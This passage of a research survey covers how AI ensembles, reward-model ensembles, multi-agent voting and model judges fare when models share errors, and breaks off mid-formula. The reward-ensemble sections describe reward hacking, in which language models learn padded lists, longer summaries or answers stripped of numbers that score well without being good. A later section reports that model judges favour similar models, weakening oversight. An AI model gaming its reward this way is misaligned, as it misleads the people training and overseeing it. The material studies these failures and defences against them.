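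Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, checked whether such gains came from using different models. They compared a two-layer mixture of six models with a version called Self-MoA, which took six answers from the best of those models. The same model combined the answers in both systems. The mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA scored 65.7%. On their own, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, so most of the answers in the mixture came from much weaker models.

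The same pattern appeared with three small specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, six answers from the best model for that subject beat all 13 mixtures that Li and colleagues tried. Mixtures did better only when the questions covered all three subjects and the system couldn't identify the subject of each question. Even then, only two mixtures beat six answers from the best all-round model, by at most 0.35 percentage points.

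Variety helped when the quality of the answers stayed the same, but quality usually mattered more. On the code benchmark, a one-standard-deviation rise in the models' average accuracy was associated with a 4.5-point gain in the combined result, compared with 1.4 points for the same rise in variety. On general knowledge, the gains were closer, at 2.6 and 1.8 points. Li and colleagues measured variety by how much the texts differed, so these figures don't show how much the combined result would gain from a similar increase in how much the models' errors differed.

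They also added a second model after combining 30 answers from the first. On general-knowledge questions, a second model that was about equally accurate raised the result by around 2%, while one that was five points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that on some tasks a strong and a weak model did worse together than two weak ones. They think the weak model ignores or misreads the strong model's more complex reasoning.

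The benefit of mixing models also depends on how a system combines them. If it picks one at random for each question, its expected accuracy is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best model. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the same limit applies when a system samples its answer from a weighted average of the models' probabilities. Other ways of combining the probabilities beat the best model on most of the paper's benchmarks.

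Yang and colleagues compare a mixed team with the average single-model team, while Li and colleagues compare it with the best one, so their results are compatible. If a designer knows which model is best for the task, a mixed team should have to beat repeated runs of that model at the same total cost. Mixing is more promising when several models are about equally good or when the tasks are hard to predict. It may also be worth some loss of accuracy if the system must survive an attack or an outage at one provider, though neither experiment tested this.

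### Why models from different companies resemble one another

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Some of the extra agreement could arise even between unrelated models, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models with the same provider or architecture had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that the way developers build them also matters.

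Models probably make similar errors partly because they learn from overlapping web text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this overlap as one reason why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper did not test this explanation. Unpredictable events also increase such correlations, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

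Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can also make models more alike. In *TokenPrint* (2026), distillation raised a Llama-based model's agreement with DeepSeek-V3 on the first token of an answer by ten percentage points, although the two shared no weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Two agents with different base models could pick up the same errors if both learned from the same model's answers.

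Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that people or other models rate highly. If many developers reward the same kinds of answers, their models may become more alike. The direct evidence, though, is mostly about variety within one model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

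Training on reasoning from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, and preference tuning removed another 4%. In a second version, trained on a wider range of sources, the losses were 38% and 23%. The two versions kept similar amounts of variety in the end, 34% and 38% of the original. The second version started from a model that had already learned from the two teachers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data. A third group of models skipped both stages, used only reinforcement learning, and kept 93%.

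Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which were not worth keeping. These figures also don't show that different models became more alike, since each could become repetitive in its own way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training a model on example answers can increase or reduce its variety, depending on the data.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were within and between models. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models, then used embeddings to score similarity, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in advertisements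 for an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that teams of different models may therefore be less diverse than they appear, but they did not establish what causes the similarity.

These scores are hard to interpret because any two sensible answers to the same request have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study had usable human answers to compare with the models'.

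Schaeffer and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for more original metaphors. The answers became more varied by the study's embedding measures, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. Since a request for a metaphor has no correct answer, similar metaphors are only indirect evidence that models will make the same mistakes.

### Searching for agents that fail differently

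Some pairs of models share fewer errors than others, so a designer can choose a team whose members tend to fail on different tasks. The direct method is to give every candidate the same test tasks, record which ones it fails, and calculate how each possible team would have done. The designer should then test the best team on new tasks, because the top score among many teams is probably partly due to luck.

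*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) introduces a way to rank teams of models without test answers. Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression. Two responses with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They removed the part of this effect that came only from the responses' length and mix of characters, then used the remaining differences to rank all 501,942 possible teams of five.

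Averaged over ten benchmarks, the 200 top-ranked teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable teams. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because there was little variety to exploit, even though the models came from 20 providers.

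Among pairs of models with similar compression scores and accuracy, those whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer errors. This is a reason for caution about measures such as K\*, which also rely on embeddings. The study covered questions with fixed answers and left tools and harnesses to future work.

Developers can train a population of agents to differ, instead of choosing from existing models. Each agent's reward is its score on the task plus a bonus for behaving differently from the others. The agents may all settle on the same strategy if the bonus is too small, but a bonus that is too large may lead them to give answers that are different but worse.

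For numerical forecasts, negative correlation learning makes this trade-off explicit. It trains each model to minimise its squared error minus a multiple of its squared distance from the team's average forecast. As described in the previous section, these two quantities determine the team's error.

A related approach preserves several strategies within one model. Preference tuning can push an agent towards a single way of doing a task, even when others work equally well. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) instead compares different continuations from the same point in a task and trains the agent to retain several that succeeded.

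Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good solutions of different kinds. One such algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. A designer could use it to find prompts for the login reviewers:

1. Choose the traits that should vary and divide their possible values into cells. The traits might be the type of bug a reviewer finds most reliably and whether it mainly reads the code or runs it.
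2. Write some starting prompts, test each on a set of known bugs, and put it in the cell that matches its traits. If several prompts belong in one cell, keep the best.
3. Pick a stored prompt at random and change it, for example by asking a language model to rewrite part of it.
4. Test the new prompt, recording its overall score and its traits.
5. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the prompt already there. Otherwise, discard it.
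6. Return to step 3 until the testing budget runs out.

The designer ends up with the best prompt found for each cell and can build a team from these prompts. Some may still be poor, since a weak prompt stays in its cell if the search finds nothing better, so the designer also needs a minimum standard. The choice of traits matters just as much, because if the cells separated prompts by length and tone, the search could produce many reviewers that sound different but miss the same bugs. Changing only the prompts also leaves every reviewer with the same base model, but step 3 could change the model as well.

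## Several models or lines of reasoning inside one system

Variety can exist within a single agent. The agent can contain several networks or scorers, or make several attempts at the same problem, while the user sees only one answer.

### Averaging separately trained networks

A deep ensemble is the simplest case. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and combining their predictions. As with averaged forecasts, the gain depends on how much the networks' errors differ.

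The spread between the networks' estimates also helps identify why a prediction is uncertain. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a mole in a photograph is cancerous. If all five give 50%, the photograph is probably ambiguous, and a doctor may need a biopsy to settle the question. If their estimates range from 5% to 95%, the average may still be 50%, but the networks were probably trained on too few moles of this kind, and more examples would help. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) draws the same distinction between ambiguity in the data and uncertainty in the model.

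Five networks cost about five times as much to train and run as one, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

A mixture-of-experts network also contains many smaller networks, called experts, but they are not redundant copies. For each token, a router picks a few experts in a layer and combines their outputs. In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, the router picks eight of 256 experts in each such layer, and one more expert always runs. An expert produces numbers for the next layer, not an answer to the user's question, so the experts cannot vote on an answer. The developer trains them together, and none of them has to be able to do the whole job. If one breaks, the others may not have learned what it did. They also depend on the same router and surrounding layers. The design saves computation by leaving most of the model idle on each token, whereas an ensemble uses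 extra computation to do the same job several times.

### Learned models of the environment

An agent that plans ahead has to predict what its actions will do. It can learn a model of its environment from recorded experience and use the model to compare plans. But a plan may look excellent only because the model is wrong about a situation missing from the records.

Suppose a developer trains five models on records of a warehouse robot driving at up to one metre per second. At that speed, all five predict a stopping distance of about half a metre, but at three metres per second their predictions range from one metre to five. The robot's planner can score a plan lower the more the models disagree, or reject it if the disagreement passes a limit. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers have used ensemble disagreement in this way in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns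 from a fixed set of records.

The method fails when the models are wrong in the same way. If every record comes from a dry floor, all five models may predict the same stopping distance, one that is far too short for a wet floor.

### Three scorers and two answers

The same idea applies to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A developer usually trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Some answers score well without being good, and the language model tends to learn to produce them, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

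Suppose three reward models score two answers.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Averaging selects A, while the other two rules select B. If A is a padded list and two of the scorers overrate lists, B is the better choice. Under the lowest-score rule, a trick succeeds only if it works on every scorer. Averaging only reduces its effect. If scores have no upper limit and the language model finds a way to add three points to one scorer's mark, the average still rises by a full point.

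But A might be an excellent, unusual answer that the third scorer misjudges. Under the lowest-score rule, that one misjudgment sets A's score, and such misjudgments become more likely as the ensemble grows. If each scorer independently underrates 10% of good answers, about 27% of good answers will get too low a score from at least one of three scorers, and about 65% from at least one of ten. Training a language model with this rule can push it towards safe, familiar answers.

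A third cautious rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score, and the winner depends on the multiple. The variance of A's scores is 0.109. Subtracting half of it leaves 0.61, so A still narrowly wins, but subtracting all of it leaves 0.56, so B wins. Subtracting five times the variance leaves A with 0.12, which is lower than any of its three original scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect these rules through one formula. If r stands for the individual scores, the combined score is

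−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)).

A very large β gives the plain average, and as β approaches zero the result approaches the lowest score. In the example, the formula switches from A to B when β falls below about 0.87. The variance penalty with a multiplier of 1/(2β) matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve. Otherwise it is an approximation and can be too pessimistic when β is small, as in the last calculation above. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five scorers, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% of the true value.

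### The 2023 experiments on reward ensembles

Two studies from 2023 tested these rules on language models that are small by current standards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preference labels, sometimes after flipping 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The five shared their pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, and differed only in the random settings of the later training.

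When the system generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest score, ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average eventually led to worse answers as the system generated more of them, but the lowest-score and variance rules did not. When Coste and colleagues instead trained the language model on the scores, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated it. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times larger to eliminate reward hacking, which made the answers worse.

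Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They tested whether shared pretraining matters, mainly using human preference data. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

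These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about unfamiliar answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task with the largest of the three sizes, the summaries that a single reward model picked from many candidates beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Simply averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well, or nearly as well, as the more cautious ways of combining them, though using the lowest score was generally worse.

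Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared errors. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data for an assistant, but about half of the assistant's answers after it was trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. In each case, all the reward models gave the changed outputs higher scores, so disagreement among them could not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training produces answers very different from the examples the reward models learned from, and that the reward models all extrapolate to these answers in the same wrong way.

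### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Later work explains this failure mathematically. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error common to all scorers and an error private to each. Averaging again shrinks only the private errors. Let P be the variance of each private error and J the number of scorers. If all these errors are independent of one another,

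expected disagreement = P × (J − 1)/J.

The common error does not appear in this formula. An answer worth 0.7 that every scorer overrates by 0.2 gets the same scores as an answer worth 0.9 that every scorer rates correctly. The developer cannot tell the two apart from the scores alone and needs outside evidence, such as a human rating or a test of the code.

Comparing more candidate answers makes the remaining scoring error more harmful, because the system tends to favor answers that the scorers overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors follow a bell curve, the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality by an expected amount of at most √(2 log K) standard deviations of that score's error, apart from any constant bias, where K is the number of candidates. This limit is 1.2 standard deviations for two candidates and 2.6 for 32.

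In their tests on real models, four scorers reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. They also compared six ways of using five scorers to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The plain average chose a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems, the best single scorer on 7.5%, and the most successful rules on 10.8%. These differences could be due to chance. Averaged over every possible choice of scorer, however, five together did better than one by 2.8 percentage points. The language model writing the answers was so weak that for most problems none of its 32 attempts was correct, and on those problems no scorer could choose a correct answer.

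*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of scorers with a shared bias still makes training converge, but on the behaviour that their biased average favours.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation because the scorers share most of one network and differ only in a final layer or a small set of added weights. Given the results on shared pretraining, such scorers may well share more errors. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the lowest-score rule to a training method that has no separate reward model.

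Caution early in training also does not guarantee a safer model at the end. *Pessimism's Paradox* studied language models that first learn from fixed data, with a penalty for straying from their starting behaviour, and then train on fresh answers. A stronger penalty in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second. This penalty is a different kind of caution from the lowest-score rule.

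### Repeated attempts followed by a vote

A system can also run one model on the same problem several times and return the most common final answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues named this method self-consistency in 2022. If five attempts at a sum end in 18, 18, 26, 18 and 20, the system returns 18, even though the three attempts that produced it may have used different steps. This works for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but two essays or programs are rarely identical, so the system needs another way to compare them.

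Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not remove a lasting bias. When Eisenstein and colleagues asked the language model PaLM 2 which of two answers was better, they therefore collected eight verdicts with the answers in each order and took the majority. Swapping the order countered any tendency to favour the answer in a particular position.

### Simulated voices in a reasoning model

Each attempt in such a vote starts from scratch, whereas a reasoning model writes one long text before answering. This text often reads like an argument, with objections, questions and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models reason better partly because they simulate a discussion between different perspectives.

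Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including a close relative of each. They then used a separate language model to identify conversational behaviour in the reasoning. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of its relative, DeepSeek-V3, to include a question followed by an answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its reasoning with the objection that a compound was not benzene, while DeepSeek-V3 did not correct itself and got the answer wrong.

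The judging model also divided each text into voices and described their personalities and expertise. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This is good evidence that it can recognise a change of speaker, but it does not establish that a text written by one model has separate speakers.

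Kim and colleagues also tested whether dialogue improves reasoning, since finding more of it in better models does not prove that it does. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they found an internal pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the pattern increased conversational behaviour, but it also increased ordinary checking of results against the target by almost six checks per problem. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an essay on the study, points out that some unknown internal process could be producing both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

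According to the essay, the training experiments are more convincing. When Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown and rewarded only correct answers in the right format, questions and conflicting perspectives became more common, although neither was directly rewarded. They also trained some models first on example dialogues and others on monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. The dialogues sped up learning in both Qwen and a small Llama model. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of problems and the one trained on monologues 28%, but the two ended up almost equally accurate. With Llama, the gap was still 40% to 18% after 150 steps.

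None of these experiments measured whether one voice catches errors that another would miss. All the voices come from the same weights, and each later voice continues a text that contains the earlier ones' mistakes. Reconciliation of opposing views hardly increased during the Qwen training, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the approaches compete instead of forming an effective ensemble.

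Other studies give more direct reasons to doubt that a model's written reflections check its answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first answering a mathematics problem. More than 90% of their later reflections kept the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) altered a written verification step in one model's reasoning and found that its confidence in the answer changed by less than one part in a billion. That was a single example, but it shows that a passage can look like a check without working as one.

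The two lines of research also seem to conflict about when models reconsider. Kim and colleagues found more dialogue on harder problems, while *First Try Matters* found more reflection on easier ones. They may be counting different things, since a model can produce dialogue about how to approach a hard problem before it has an answer to recheck. Simulated dialogue probably helps models search for solutions, but the case for treating the voices as independent checkers is much weaker. For a real check, it would be better for a system to start a fresh attempt without the earlier text or run the calculation in code.

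### Ensembles against adversarial inputs

An attacker can often make a network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people barely notice. An ensemble of networks might resist such an attack because the altered image has to fool several members, although changes that fool one network often fool others.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble inside a single image classifier. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and classifiers attached to several of its layers each make a prediction. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It adjusts the scores to keep any single layer or class from dominating, then takes one of the higher scores for each class instead of the average. They tested the classifier against an attacker who could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.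 They reported that it stayed correct on 72% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and on 48% from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the published code and attacked it again. Under the standard automated attack, its accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Such attacks calculate which small changes to an image would push the classifier towards a mistake, and the noise and CrossMax made those calculations unreliable. They therefore created the attack images using a plain average in place of CrossMax, averaged their calculations over many random runs, and tested the images on the original classifier. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89% and 64% on unaltered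 images.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that an error in the first version of this retest let the attack make changes up to twenty times larger than the limit, and argued that the defence kept some robustness against a correct attack. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. The defence does keep some robustness, but far less than the original tests suggested.

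Several studies have found limits to ensembles as a defence against attacks. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, noted that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed specifically to defeat them. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), combining 50 noisy runs of one network raised accuracy by about eight points under weak attacks but lowered it under strong ones, probably because most runs were then wrong and combining them made the error more consistent. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. On inputs that included attacks prepared against other models, the ensembles were less accurate on average than some single models.

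*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes methods that reduce shared weaknesses by training the members of an ensemble together, so that a change to the input that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. An attacker who knows about the ensemble will still look for a change that fools enough members at once, so a fair test has to include this kind of attack.

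## Experiments on whether AI agents fail together

Researchers can measure how often agents fail together by giving many of them the same tasks. Some of the clearest evidence comes from programming tasks, because running a program on a test shows whether its output is right.

### Twenty-seven student programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same program without discussing it. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and counted a failure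 whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those tests. Drawing the programs from two universities did not prevent shared failures, since each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both.

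Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. At least two students checked for only one of these angles. Because the rest of their programs differed, this fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times. But the first program failed every time the second did.

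Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge, not the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. When some proponents of N-version programming criticised their work, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that a voting system may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that voting was useless.

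### The same program written by coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five harnesses and asked each for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those passed all of the next million tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. The excess was much larger among programs written in the same language. Two or more of the 13 Pascal programs, for example, failed together on 419 tests, compared with about three expected if their failures were independent.

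In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed some tests, the two programs failed exactly the same tests. These pairs included programs written in different languages and programs written by different companies' agents.

One geometric mistake accounts for most of the overlap. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the failures were concentrated in two of these. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle that contains them has the longest side as its diameter and does not pass through the third point. Many of the programs instead calculated the larger circle that passes through all three points, and wrongly concluded that the points did not fit.

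Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions are hard but not ambiguous. The ambiguity that Ron and colleagues identify affects two other conditions, which compare angles. A program can measure the angle between two lines from either side, and both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic. But the specification requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the two methods can disagree in borderline cases. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed on some of these cases.

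Rewriting an ambiguous sentence could remove such failures from every version, but it would not help an agent that understands the question and then calculates the wrong circle. The boundary between the two problems is also debatable. In the original experiment, four students had similar trouble with the comparison function. They compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers.

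Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible teams of three programs and counted a team failure when at least two members failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team, and 11,844 teams (68%) had no failures.

These averages make the benefit look larger than it was for most programs. One program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so outvoting that one program accounted for most of the fall from 387 to 131. Of the 11,844 perfect teams, 10,296 contained at least two perfect programs, which were enough to win every vote. In the other 1,548, at least two programs sometimes failed, but no two failed on the same test. No team failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against the worst program. But the teams that failed averaged about 416 failures, usually because at least two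 members had made the same mistake.

### Two hundred and twenty-four programming problems

Both earlier experiments used a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests, then simulated teams of the remaining programs that decided by majority vote. A program or team counted as solving a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for teams of three and 0.91 for teams of five.

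To find out how much shared failures reduced the benefit, they calculated what they call redundancy effectiveness:

(team's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability expected with independent failures − members' average reliability).

A value of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have if the members had failed independently, and 0 means that it did not help. Teams of three scored 0.43 and teams of five scored 0.44. Voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, so it would have raised it to roughly 0.95 if the members had failed independently.

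When all the programs in a team came from one model, effectiveness was only 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Varying the language or the prompt made less difference than varying the model.

| What the three programs had in common | Effectiveness if the same | Effectiveness if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

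Mixing models was no more reliable than using the best one alone. Teams drawn from the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Some pairs did complement each other well. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same underlying fault: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values were. Such differences in failure patterns can help a vote on the tests used, but programs with the same fault may all fail on some other input. Counting failures can therefore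 make a team look more diverse than it is.

### Answers to questions

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which reported the 60% agreement on wrong answers described earlier, also compares 349 models on a harder set of questions with up to ten options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the analysis accounted for whether they shared a developer or an architecture.

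Counting agreement only when both models are wrong ignores the questions on which one of them is right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

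The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models would give the same answer if each had its usual accuracy on every question and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Unrelated models would score 0, and the maximum is 1. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are both almost undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ.

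Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models were more alike.

### Judgements of other models' answers

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

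*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested one possible cause of this pattern, which is that judges mark answers by comparing them with their own. Such a judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself and rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A model that supervises similar models could miss errors for the same reason.

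The same research simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the proportion would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

### A market of identical forecasters

Begin and colleagues tested whether a market could combine the judgements of identical agents better than a vote. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on which of two answers to a question was true. Each started with $100 and bet only when its confidence in an answer exceeded the market price. The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters under the effective-number formula.

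The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market brought no large gain. In a separate test, markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, with no upward trend as the number of copies grew.

Across four model families, the average correlation between models from different families was 0.40, so ten such agents would count as about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy.

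Begin and colleagues also traced part of the correlation to preference tuning by comparing versions of Tulu 3 released from different stages of training. Preference tuning raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. This is more direct evidence about shared errors than the studies of variety in wording described earlier, but it still covers only copies of one model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so all these correlations may be higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

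### Similar models or hard questions

These results depend on how often unrelated agents would fail together. The similarity score of Goel and colleagues assumes that an unrelated model is equally likely to be right on every question, but even unrelated models would tend to fail on the hard ones. The hiring simulation has the same problem, because every firm used the same job description. An applicant who lacked the necessary skills ought to have done badly at every firm.

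Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, measured how much difficulty matters. Garg had also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used item response theory, a method for analysing exams, in which

probability that model j gets question i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

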